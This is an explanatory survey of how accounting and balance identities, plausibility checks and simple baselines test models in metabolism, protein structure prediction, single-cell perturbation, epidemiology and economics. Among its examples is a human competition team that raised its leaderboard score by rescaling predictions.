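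### Why maximising growth exploits free energy

Flux-balance analysis searches for the fluxes that give the fastest growth, and growth takes energy. If a model contains an erroneous energy-generating cycle, the search will usually use it to increase growth. Errors that waste energy distort the predictions less, because the search avoids the wasteful reactions where it can. A planner similarly tends to select actions whose value is overestimated.

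The effect can be extreme when modellers combine several models. In *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design*, Wei, Cai and colleagues (2024) looked for genes from other species that would help a microbe make more of a product. They started with a model that pooled 28,301 reactions from 108 models in BiGG. In this model, a cell could make 100 molecules of acetate from one molecule of glucose. The true limit is three, because glucose has six carbon atoms and acetate has two.

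Most BiGG models had passed the energy test individually. But two models may describe the same reaction differently, or allow it to run in opposite directions, and combining them can create a cycle that neither contains. A world model assembled from separately tested parts could fail the same way, so an inspector would have to test the whole as well as the parts.

Wei and colleagues wrote a program to help clean up the pooled model. It gives each suspect reaction a penalty, removes reactions with high penalties until the impossible result disappears, and then restores them one at a time to find which one caused it. They used it to correct 45 unbalanced reactions, change the direction of 12 and delete 175. The final model no longer exceeded the theoretical limit for any metabolite. Because they kept removing errors until the model met these limits, meeting them is not independent evidence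 that the remaining reactions are right.

Thermodynamics provides another way to exclude impossible cycles. Each substance has a chemical potential, which depends on its chemical nature and concentration, and a reaction can run only in the direction that lowers the total potential. De Martino and colleagues check a set of fluxes by searching for potentials that allow every active reaction to run in its given direction. This rules out a closed loop such as A → B → C → A, because the potential cannot fall at every step and end where it began.

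But an energy-generating cycle can pass this check. The cycle turns ADP into ATP, which the cell then uses for growth. Because the check leaves out the growth reaction, the active reactions it covers need not form a closed loop. If the potentials can take any value, the method can assign ATP a lower potential than the ADP and phosphate it is made from, so that making ATP counts as thermodynamically favorable. Fritzemeier and colleagues cite a theorem that suitable potentials exist for any set of fluxes without a closed internal loop.

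Charging ATP in a cell takes energy. Some methods account for this with measured equilibrium constants, which show how far a reaction runs before it stops, and realistic limits on concentrations. These methods prevent a model from charging ATP directly without an energy source. However, they require constants for all the key reactions in a cycle, and they may not block a cycle that spreads its energy gain over several steps, each small enough to stay within the limits.

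The energy test does not need these constants. It adds a reaction that splits ATP inside the model, which turns any energy-generating cycle for ATP into a closed loop. The added reaction must run only in the direction that releases energy. Müller and colleagues prove that if every reaction in a network can run both ways, the ban on perpetual motion rules out nothing. The test therefore requires knowing which way reactions can run, which the stoichiometric matrix does not contain.

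### Automated testing and curation

Lieven and colleagues developed MEMOTE, a program that runs both tests. It also checks whether a model can make the ingredients of a new cell, and whether its genes, metabolites and reactions have standard labels that link them to databases. It can rerun the tests whenever somebody edits the model, so modellers can find new errors soon after they are introduced.

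MEMOTE combines the results into an overall score between 0 and 100 per cent. *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* notes that a high score mostly shows that the builders followed the field's standards. The score gives extra weight to consistency, but better labels can raise it too. *BiGG Models 2020* reports that the average score of the database's models in one file format rose from 66 to 73 per cent between two releases, mostly because of improved labels. Labels make a model easier to reuse but don't change its predictions.

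Some programs also correct the errors they find. *MCC* (Mostolizadeh, Mier and Dräger, 2025) presents one that balances mass and charge. The program collects possible formulas and charges for each metabolite from several databases, then uses a logic solver to choose a combination that balances as many reactions as it can. It sets aside reactions that conflict with the rest, tries to reintroduce them one by one, and reports those that still don't balance.

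The researchers used the program on a model of *Corynebacterium tuberculostearicum*, a bacterium found in the human nose. In the first draft, they had set the charge of every metabolite to zero, so every reaction balanced in charge even though the charges were wrong. When they put in realistic charges, the imbalances appeared and the program could work on them.

The program assumes that most reactions are right, and it adds hydrogen ions to a reaction when that balances it. These are reasonable ways to repair a draft model, but the balance is then only weak evidence that the formulas are correct. The reactions it could not balance are more informative, because they show where to check for errors.

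The researchers still had to remove an energy-generating cycle by hand, which they did by making one reaction irreversible. They then simulated growth on a synthetic medium that imitates nasal fluid. The model predicted no growth, even though the bacterium lives in the nose. It predicted growth after they added two nutrients to the medium, but it was unclear whether nasal fluid contains one of them. The error could be in the model or in the recipe for the medium, and neither balance test could show which.

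### What a balanced model can still get wrong

A model in which every reaction is blocked passes both tests, because it creates no matter and no energy. Fritzemeier and colleagues therefore required their repaired models to grow. In *Exploring the metabolic profile of A. baumannii for antimicrobial development*, Leonidou, Xia and colleagues (2024) came across a model of a hospital bacterium that could not grow even with every nutrient available.

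Even in models that grow, the balances do not fully determine the fluxes. De Martino and colleagues analysed a model of *E. coli* with 2,382 reactions and 1,668 metabolites. The equation Sv = 0 provides at most 1,668 independent constraints on the 2,382 fluxes, so the null space of S, within which the fluxes can vary, has at least 714 dimensions. If S is correct and the cell is in a steady state, any error in the predicted fluxes lies in this null space.

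The limits on the fluxes exclude some of these possibilities, and maximising growth excludes more, but several different sets of fluxes may still give the same maximum growth. In the cell with two enzymes, growth reaches its maximum of 10 whether all of N passes through the first enzyme, all through the second, or some through each.

This matters when a researcher looks for an enzyme that an antibiotic could block. To simulate the drug, the researcher sets the flux through the enzyme to zero and maximises growth again. If the drug blocks the first enzyme, all of N goes through the second in the model, and growth stays at 10. But a real cell might have switched off the gene for the second enzyme, or that enzyme might be too slow to take over, and then the drug would slow or stop growth. Most genome-scale models do not include gene regulation or enzyme kinetics (how an enzyme's speed depends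 on conditions), so a model with perfect balances can still be wrong about the drug.

Seif, Monk and colleagues (2019), in *A computational knowledge-base elucidates the response of Staphylococcus aureus to different media*, measured how well a repaired model predicts such outcomes. They started from an existing model of *S. aureus*, a bacterium that causes dangerous infections. This model could charge 13 kinds of energy carrier from nothing. It also predicted the same growth with and without oxygen, perhaps because a cell that gets energy from nothing has little need for oxygen. The researchers removed the energy-generating cycles and revised much of the rest of the model. The new model could not create energy from nothing, and its predicted growth fell by 52 per cent without oxygen.

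They then compared the model's predictions with experiments. For each gene, the model predicted whether the bacterium could grow without it, and 85 per cent of these predictions agreed with the experiments. The model also predicted which of 69 carbon sources, such as sugars and amino acids, could feed the bacterium, but only 68 per cent of these predictions agreed. The bacterium grew on 53 of the 69, so predicting growth on all of them would have been right about 77 per cent of the time.

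In eleven cases, the model predicted growth but the bacterium did not grow. Seif and colleagues suggest that such errors may arise because the model lacks regulation and kinetics. For example, *S. aureus* controls the genes it needs to convert the amino acids arginine and proline, which the model does not represent. In ten other cases, including acetate, the bacterium grew on a carbon source but the model predicted no growth. Some organisms can live on acetate using the glyoxylate shunt, a pathway that Seif and colleagues had removed from the old model because *S. aureus* lacks it. The new model could use acetate if it also had the amino acid glutamate, so the simulated medium may again be partly at fault.

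These two kinds of error have different consequences for a safety claim, such as the claim that a microbe cannot make more than a certain amount of a toxin. Regulation and slow enzymes can only reduce what the reactions would otherwise allow. So if the list of reactions is complete and the stoichiometry and limits are right, the model's predicted maximum is an upper limit on steady production, even if nobody knows how the cell regulates its genes. The eleven cases in which the model predicted growth and the bacterium did not grow are consistent with such a limit. The other ten violate it, because the predicted maximum was zero and the bacterium grew.

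Neither balance test detects a missing reaction, because removing a reaction cannot make a model fail either test. Removing reactions is also the usual way to repair a model that has failed. If the real cell can use a removed reaction, the repair may turn a production limit that was too high into one that is too low. A bioengineer who relies on a limit that is too high will be disappointed by the yield, but a limit that is too low is the more dangerous error when the model is used to rule out a toxin.

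A list of reactions can also become incomplete when the cell changes. Microbes can acquire genes from other species, and bioengineers insert them deliberately. After cleaning up their pooled model, Wei and colleagues used it to add foreign reactions to *E. coli*. For 224 of 300 products, at least one addition raised the maximum yield from glucose. A limit calculated for the original cell would not apply to the altered one, although both models could pass every test of mass and energy balance.

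## Plausibility tests for learned models of proteins and cells

A metabolic model lists its reactions, so an inspector can check them against the conservation of matter. Many newer models in biology are neural networks that learn from examples to predict the shape of a protein or the response of a cell. They contain no list of reactions, so an inspector has to test their predictions instead. A predicted molecule must satisfy many rules of chemistry, but there are hardly any rules for checking the predicted activity of a cell's genes.

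### Checking the geometry of a predicted molecule

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs are small molecules, or ligands, that work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Docking software predicts a ligand's pose, meaning its position and shape in the pocket. Researchers usually score a pose by its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance between the atoms' predicted positions and their positions in a measured structure. By convention, a pose counts as correct if its RMSD is within 2 ångströms (Å). For scale, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

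A pose can meet this standard and still be chemically impossible. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, present a program that looks for such faults. These are some of its checks:

| Check | What the pose must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Same molecule | The atoms, bonds and chirality match those of the real ligand |
| Bond lengths and angles | None is more than 25 per cent outside its normal range |
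| Flat rings | The atoms of an aromatic ring lie within 0.25 Å of a common plane |
| Strain | The energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
| Clashes | No atom of the ligand is closer to an atom of the protein than 0.75 times the sum of their radii |
| Overlap | Less than 7.5 per cent of the ligand's volume overlaps the protein |

Chirality is the handedness that distinguishes some molecules from their mirror images. A ligand cannot change its handedness by bending or turning, so the chirality check is exact. The checks on distances and energies are approximate, and Buttenschoen and colleagues chose limits that nearly all measured structures satisfy. They set the strain limit at 100, although earlier researchers had proposed 7, and at 100 the check rejects only one measured structure in each of the two test sets. Such generous limits make false alarms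 rare, but they also let moderately strained poses pass.

Even so, the checks changed the ranking of the software. On 85 well-known protein-ligand pairs, a neural network called DiffDock placed 72 per cent of ligands within 2 Å, and Gold, a conventional docking program, placed 67 per cent. When the poses also had to be chemically valid, DiffDock's score fell to 47 per cent and Gold's to 64 per cent. Another network, TankBind, fell from 59 to 6 per cent, often because it got the ligand's handedness wrong.

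A pose can pass the checks and still be in the wrong place. On 308 newer structures that none of the networks had trained on, DiffDock produced more valid poses than the other networks, but only 12 per cent of its poses were both valid and within 2 Å of the measured position. Buttenschoen and colleagues also tried to repair the poses by moving the ligand's atoms to lower the energy. This made many more of them valid, and in one case reduced the RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. DiffDock still did worse than the conventional programs, because a small adjustment does not move a ligand from the wrong pocket to the right one.

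Newer networks do much better on this benchmark. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold3, a model from Google DeepMind, has a success rate of 80.5 per cent on a later version of the benchmark, or 93.2 per cent when the user specifies the binding pocket. Some developers now also enforce the rules directly. According to *Data driven selection of consensus docking pipelines for structure based hit identification*, Boltz-2x steers each structure away from clashes while generating it. For such a model, passing a clash test is weak evidence that the underlying network has learned any chemistry.

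### Editing the pocket

AlphaFold3 is a co-folding model, which predicts the shape of a protein and the pose of its ligand together. Such a model may have learned how atoms attract and repel each other, or it may have learned only that proteins with a certain sequence usually hold a certain ligand in a certain place. Either would give the right answer for a familiar protein, but only a model that has learned how atoms interact will correctly predict the effect of changing the binding pocket.

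Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used this difference to design metamorphic tests based on chemistry. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division and binds ATP. The ATP molecule is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in the pocket. The researchers found the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of the ATP and replaced all of them in three ways:

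- with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP;
- with phenylalanine, a bulky residue that repels water, which also fills the pocket;
- with residues as different as possible in size and polarity, for example a large, water-repelling one in place of a small, polar one.

On chemical grounds, the ATP should leave the pocket in each case. The researchers checked this by simulating the physical forces on the ATP. They also gave the same edited sequences to four co-folding models: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

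| Pocket | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | All four find the pose, with an RMSD from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All four keep the same binding mode |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Some poses shift, but all still favour the old pocket; in RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 the ATP stays entirely inside |
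| Dissimilar residues | 0.00 | All four leave the ATP in the old pocket and hardly change its pose |

The glycine edit is a weak test because it leaves an empty pocket in which ATP can still touch the protein's backbone. In the simulation, the ATP stayed there 42 per cent of the time, so a model that leaves it in place may be right. The other two edits are stronger tests because they leave no room or no attraction for the ATP, and several of the predictions contained overlapping atoms. The simulation is also a model, and nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, but overlapping atoms are a fault whatever the simulation predicts.

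To find out how common the problem is, Masters and colleagues applied the three edits to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the poses that AlphaFold3 had predicted correctly before the edits stayed the same after each kind of edit. A co-folding model always returns a position for the ligand, so it cannot directly predict that nothing binds. It could give that position a low confidence score, but AlphaFold3 did not do so reliably. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, between 42 and 52 per cent kept the original pose after an edit, compared with 78 per cent when there was no edit.

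Memorising particular complexes cannot fully explain these results. The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, but not on the researchers' second example, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models still predicted almost the same pose for MEK1's inhibitor after every edit, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom never found the right pose. Masters and colleagues point out that most co-folding models look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as part of the input. Editing a few residues probably does not change which relatives the search returns, so much of the input stays the same.

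The researchers also edited the ligand by adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. Boltz-1 left the glucose near its original site even after the last addition, when the simulated probability of binding was zero. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers counted as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the glucose was still bound 81 per cent of the time at that point, and only 6 per cent after the second group. We can infer from chemistry that adding methyl groups should weaken binding, but not at which step the glucose should leave, so the test is stronger evidence against Boltz-1's final prediction than for Chai-1's first one.

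Another series of tests replaced the negative phosphates of ATP with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With three such groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the ligand out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it. The models therefore respond to some changes in chemistry, but too weakly.

Work on Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, suggests a similar mixture. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to sample both the rare and the common structures that the model can generate. The model produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tested whether Boltz-2 could identify molecules that bind to a protein. Boltz-2 matched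 or beat a computationally intensive physical calculation for one protein and did worse than ordinary docking for another. It tended to do better when the binders resembled molecules in a database that supplied much of its training data.

### Small changes in the sequence

Proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, cite a finding that the structures of two proteins with half their residues in common typically align to within about 1 Å. They used this to test RoseTTAFold, an earlier model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. For each protein, they searched for a few residue replacements that would change the predicted shape as much as possible, allowing only replacements that are common among related natural proteins.

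The worst replacements Jha and colleagues found moved the predicted structure by only 0.1 Å for some proteins but by up to 34 Å, roughly the width of a small protein, for others. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) also reports very large shifts in AlphaFold's predictions after changes to five residues out of hundreds or thousands. Jha and colleagues found that the predictions that moved most were generally the furthest from the measured structure. An inspector could therefore treat a large shift as a warning when no measured structure exists.

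But a few real proteins do change shape after a small change in sequence, so a jump does not prove that a prediction is wrong. A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. If a second shape is almost as stable, replacing a single residue can make it the more stable one, for example by removing a contact that only the first shape has. The whole chain may then refold. Jha and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them rare. A model that jumps for many proteins is almost certainly flawed, but only an experiment can show whether a single jump is an error or a discovery.

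The test also has a large gap, because a model that predicted the same shape for every version of a protein would pass it perfectly. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) found something close to this in AlphaFold3. They took 200 proteins that were not in its training data and replaced more and more of their residues with damaging ones, such as large polar residues in place of small water-repelling ones. Even with 40 per cent of the residues replaced, AlphaFold3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20 per cent replaced, its average confidence score was 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence.

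Feldman and colleagues did not make the mutants either, and some proteins may tolerate the milder changes. So they also tested 15 proteins that switch between folds, mutating the residues or regions that earlier experiments had linked to the switch. AlphaFold3 again mostly kept the original fold. ESMFold, a model that does not look up related sequences, changed its predictions much sooner, but nobody has checked whether the new shapes are right.

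Testers who compare predictions with measured structures don't have to guess how much a mutation should change a protein's structure. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares the predicted and measured deformation around point mutations. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 had similar, limited accuracy, and both did especially poorly on the mutations that disturb a protein most.

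AlphaFold3's confidence scores cannot replace such a comparison. The software generates several candidate structures and ranks them, but Feldman and colleagues found that the top-ranked of five candidates was the most accurate only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. The average loss of accuracy was small because the candidates were usually alike. Confidence was also higher when the training data contained a protein of similar shape, so the scores may partly measure that similarity.

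### Why no balance fixes a cell's response

When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, and the number of copies measures its activity. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists use CRISPR tools to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene, then count the RNA copies of all genes in each cell. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced GEARS, one of the models that learn from these experiments to predict the effects of untested perturbations.

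RNA obeys a balance, but it is of little use as a test. Suppose a cell makes k copies of a gene per hour and breaks down a fraction d of the existing copies per hour. The number of copies r changes at the rate

dr/dt = k − dr,

and settles at r = k/d. If k is 20 and d is 0.5, the cell ends up with 40 copies. A model that predicts 80 copies also satisfies the balance if k has risen to 40. A perturbation can change both rates through the cell's regulation, and Perturb-seq measures only r, so the equation permits any number of copies that is not negative. In metabolism, by contrast, one reaction uses up what another makes, and the fixed proportions link their rates. RNA copies of one gene do not turn into copies of another.

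One simple metamorphic test that remains is to check whether a model predicts fewer RNA copies of a gene when CRISPR represses it, as there should be. A model that predicts a rise is wrong, unless the repression failed. But this test checks only one number in a prediction that may contain more than 19,000, and the repressed gene's response is the easiest to guess. An inspector has to check the other numbers against an experiment.

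### Beating a simple baseline

An experiment can measure a model's error, but judging whether that error is small requires a baseline. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven neural networks with baselines that contain almost no biology. Five of the networks were foundation models, first trained on data from huge numbers of cells.

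One of their datasets came from a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other half. The main baseline adds the effects of the two genes:

predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither.

The activities are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying changes. If activating A doubles the RNA of some third gene and activating B triples it, the baseline predicts that activating both will increase it sixfold. The baseline's training data include no pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

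The additive baseline is right whenever two genes act independently, so the interesting cases are interactions, where the response to a pair differs from the sum of the responses to each gene alone. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. The additive baseline cannot predict any of them, but a second baseline, which always predicts no change, can predict some. In the example above, it predicts no increase where the sum predicts a sixfold one, and this difference counts as a predicted interaction. None of the networks identified interactions better than this second baseline.

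The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the same response for every gene, the average across all the training perturbations. No network consistently beat it, but a linear model trained on perturbations of a different cell line did. Perturbation data thus helped more than the large collections of cells used to train the foundation models.

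Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple baseline that outperformed the best neural networks, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, which they chose because the papers presenting GEARS and two of the foundation models had used them. Their comparison cannot show how the networks would do with better training data.

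The main reply concerns the choice of metric. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from 2026, notes that in several recent benchmarks researchers looked for metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". There is good reason to question the usual error measures, because they favour predicting the average response. That is a safe guess, since many perturbations have effects in common and a wrong guess about a specific effect increases the error. But the average response is the same whichever gene is perturbed, so it can't help someone choose which gene to perturb. A model with a larger average error could still be better for that choice. This supports using a metric that fits the purpose, though such a metric can have weaknesses of its own.

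### Raising a score without better predictions

The Virtual Cell Challenge, a competition run by a research organisation called the Arc Institute, exposed one of these weaknesses. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams tried to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when experimenters repress particular genes. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, three metrics determined the score:

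- the mean absolute error across all genes;
- a differential expression score, which measures whether a model identifies the genes whose activity rises or falls;
- a perturbation discrimination score, which measures whether each predicted response is closer to the true response to that perturbation than to the responses to others.

The discrimination score was meant to catch models that predict the same average response every time. But a team could raise it by multiplying all its predicted changes by a large number. Suppose there are two genes, and repressing X truly changes their activity by (3, 2), while repressing Y changes it by (1, 0). A model predicts (1, 1) for X. The distance to a true response is the sum of the differences:

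| Prediction for X | Distance to X's true response | Distance to Y's true response | Mean error per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1.5 |
| (5, 5) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2.5 |

The original prediction is closer to Y's response, so it fails. After multiplication by five, it is closer to X's response and passes, although its error has grown. To see why, let p be the predicted change in a gene, t the true change, and c the multiplier. Once cp is larger in size than t for every gene, the distance is

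c × (sum of |p|) − (sum of sign(p) × t).

The first term is the same for every response in the comparison, so it does not affect which one is closest. The second term depends only on whether the model predicted a rise or a fall in each gene. A large multiplier therefore removes the sizes of the predicted changes from the score.

The mean absolute error should have penalised this, but almost every model did worse than the baseline on it. The rules did not lower a model's score any further once it fell below the baseline, so teams could ignore the metric. The third-placed team chose a multiplier specifically to improve its discrimination score. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (2025), a blog post written as the competition was ending, reports that some transformations of random data scored higher than the top models.

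The Arc Institute maintains that the leading teams still needed real biological signal, particularly for the differential expression score. It added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven metrics, which is harder to win by exploiting a single metric. Simple methods remained competitive. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes the company's entry, which used a type of regression model dating from 1970. The entry led the competition for a while and finished 15th.

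Testing models on unfamiliar cells also makes a test more demanding. In Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers provide no training set and ask for predictions in six cell lines whose responses to perturbation were not in the models' training data. A model that has learned only the average response in familiar cells should do worse here than in those cells. The results will still depend on the metrics, and will apply directly only to the perturbations measured.

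Most of the options available to a planning AI lie outside any such test. The 19,264 genes in the leukaemia dataset form about 186 million pairs, of which the experimenters activated 124. An optimiser that searches all the pairs for the largest predicted benefit will almost certainly choose an untested one, and may choose it because the model overestimates its benefit. An inspector could use a computer to reject a protein design with overlapping atoms, but checking a proposed gene pair requires perturbing those genes in real cells and measuring the response.

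## Accounting identities for people and money

A model of a cell can predict almost any combination of RNA counts without violating an accounting identity. Models of people and money are easier to check, because people and money move between places where someone can count them. When a family moves from Leeds to Glasgow, the population of Leeds falls and that of Glasgow rises, and a pound that leaves one bank account enters another. A model that includes the departure but not the arrival is wrong, even if nobody knows how many people moved or how much money changed hands.

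Under Kirchhoff's current law, a similar rule in electrical engineering, the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. Hutters and Mendel (2025), in *Modeling Economic Systems as Multiport Networks*, model economies as circuits and require that whatever enters a connection at one terminal leaves at the other. They note that ordinary diagrams of an economy show what flows where but not why, so they pair each flow with an incentive that drives it. Accounting identities don't explain why money moves either, so a model can send every pound to the right account and still get the amounts wrong.

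### Populations and epidemics

The number of people in a country changes only through births, deaths and migration:

population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + arrivals − departures.

Most rich countries register nearly all births and deaths, but many have only rough estimates of migration. A new census provides an independent check on these figures. In England and Wales, the 2011 census found about 464,000 more people than statisticians had expected from the 2001 census and later records. The Office for National Statistics concluded that the main cause was probably immigration that its surveys had missed, particularly from central and eastern Europe.

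Epidemic models use a similar balance. The simplest divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how fast the disease spreads and γ how fast people recover. Each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, because everyone who leaves one group joins another. The three rates of change therefore add up to zero, and S + I + R = N at all times, even as the number of infected people changes.

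A neural network that forecasts the three groups separately can break this identity, which proves the forecast wrong. But a model that satisfies the identity can have any value of β. If β is 1.5 times γ and nearly everyone starts out susceptible, about 58 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease. If β is three times γ, about 94 per cent does. A health ministry would plan very differently for these two epidemics, but both satisfy the identity at every moment. Checking the identity also won't reveal the error in a model that moves people from the recovered group back to the susceptible one when the disease actually leaves lifelong immunity.

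### Contacts that both sides report

To predict who infects whom, modellers need to know how often people of different ages meet. They usually ask a sample of people to record their contacts for a day. Let Nᵢ be the number of people in group i, and Cᵢⱼ the average number of contacts that each of them has with people in group j. Every meeting between a child and an adult is a contact for both of them, so the totals for the two groups must agree:

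Nᵢ Cᵢⱼ = Nⱼ Cⱼᵢ.

Suppose a town's 1,000 children report an average of 8 contacts a day with adults, or 8,000 in total. The town's 4,000 adults report an average of 1.5 contacts a day with children, or 6,000 in total. If nobody meets people from outside the town, the two totals should be equal, so at least one of the averages is wrong. The residual of 2,000 does not show which one. Adults may forget brief meetings, or children may count people they only walked past.

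A common remedy is to average the two totals, which gives 7,000 contacts, or 7 per child and 1.75 per adult. The figures now balance, but the true total could still be 6,000, 8,000 or something else, and the difference can decide whether an outbreak grows. Suppose a disease passes only between children and adults, and each daily contact leads to 0.3 infections over the course of an illness. With 8,000 contacts, an infected child infects 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 adults, and each of them infects 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 children. Cases therefore grow by a factor of 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 over two rounds of infection, or 1.2 per round on average.

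| Assumed total contacts | Per child | Per adult | Average growth in cases per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6 | 1.5 | × 0.90 |
| 7,000 | 7 | 1.75 | × 1.05 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 2 | × 1.20 |

All three rows satisfy the identity, but the outbreak dies out in the first and grows in the other two. If both groups had forgotten a quarter of their contacts, their reports would have matched, but both would have been a quarter too low.

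The same identity applies to sexual partners. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, both must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners. *Why Do Men Report More Opposite-Sex Sexual Partners Than Women?* (Mitchell, Mercer and colleagues, 2019) examined a British survey of about 15,000 people aged 16 to 74. The men reported an average of about 14 lifetime partners and the women about 7.

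The researchers found several partial explanations. A few people, more often men, gave very high numbers, and limiting these reduced the gap from 7 to about 5.5. Men were also more likely to estimate their total than to count, and women tended to have more conservative attitudes to casual sex, which may have made them less willing to report some partners. After adjusting for all of this, a gap of between 2 and 3 partners remained. Some of it may be genuine, because the population is not really closed. Some partners live abroad, have since died or, like sex workers, are unlikely to answer a survey. Modelling how infections spread requires the true numbers, which can't be worked out from the identity.

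### A balance sheet for a small economy

With money, one person's financial asset is another's debt. A bank deposit, for example, is the customer's asset and the bank's debt. *Monetary Economics* (Godley and Lavoie, 2007) sets out a way to build stock-flow consistent models, in which every payment has a payer and a recipient, every financial asset has a matching liability, and the payments fully explain how assets and liabilities change.

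The table below covers an example economy with households, firms and a bank. Assets are positive and debts are negative. The table lists each sector's net worth with a minus sign, so that every column adds up to zero.

| Balance sheet | Households | Firms | Bank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Deposits | 80 | 20 | −100 | 0 |
| Loans | 0 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Net worth | −80 | −40 | 0 | −120 |
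| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for deposits and loans add up to zero, but the row for machines does not, because a machine is an asset with no matching liability. All financial claims cancel out, so the net worth of the whole economy equals the value of its machines. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (Terry-Doyle and Barrett, 2025) uses the same rule for a larger model with two kinds of firms and a central bank.

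Next, suppose firms pay wages of 50 during the year, of which 10 go to workers who build new machines for the firms. Households spend 45. Firms pay interest of 4 to the bank, which pays the same amount to depositors. In the next table, a plus marks money coming in and a minus marks money going out. Adding to a deposit therefore counts as a minus for the household and a plus for the bank.

| Payments | Households | Firms | Bank | Sum |
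|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption | −45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Interest on loans | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Interest on deposits | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| New deposits | −9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| New loans | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the end of the year, households have deposits of 89. Firms have machines worth 130, deposits of 20 and debts of 109, so their net worth is 41. The households' 89 and the firms' 41 add up to 130, the value of the machines, which confirms that the payments and the balance sheets agree.

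If a programmer forgets to record the firms' interest payment, the row for interest on loans and the firms' column both add up to 4 instead of 0, and the missing entry is where they cross. But if the programmer enters wages of 60 instead of 50 for both households and firms, households will save 19, firms will borrow 19, and every sum will still be zero.

The table contains six amounts, each of which appears twice. Requiring the columns to balance adds only two independent constraints, because if two columns add up to zero, the third must as well. Four of the amounts can therefore take any value. Once we know the wages, the consumption and the two interest payments, the accounts determine the new deposits and loans, but we need a theory or data to find those first four amounts.

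### Walras's law and the redundant equation

Economists use the fact that one of the balances is redundant to check their models. Suppose that person i owns a quantity eᵢₖ of good k and wants to have xᵢₖ, and that its price is pₖ. If we count money that people keep as one of the goods, each person can only plan to buy what they can pay for:

Σₖ pₖ(xᵢₖ − eᵢₖ) = 0.

Adding these budgets up for everyone gives

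Σₖ pₖzₖ = 0,

where zₖ is the excess demand for good k, or how much more of it people want than there is. This is Walras's law, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. It holds at any prices, including prices at which some markets do not balance. For example, if people want £9 more bread than there is on sale, they must want £9 less of other things, such as labour or bank deposits. And if every market except one is in balance, the last one must be too.

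A modeller can therefore leave out one equation, solve the rest, and check whether the omitted one holds. In the small economy, the modeller could leave out the requirement that the bank's new deposits equal its new loans. The households' budget gives new deposits of 9 and the firms' budget gives new loans of 9, so the requirement holds. If the program fails to charge firms the interest of 4, they need to borrow only 5. The bank would then have 9 in new deposits and 5 in new loans, which shows that a payment is missing.

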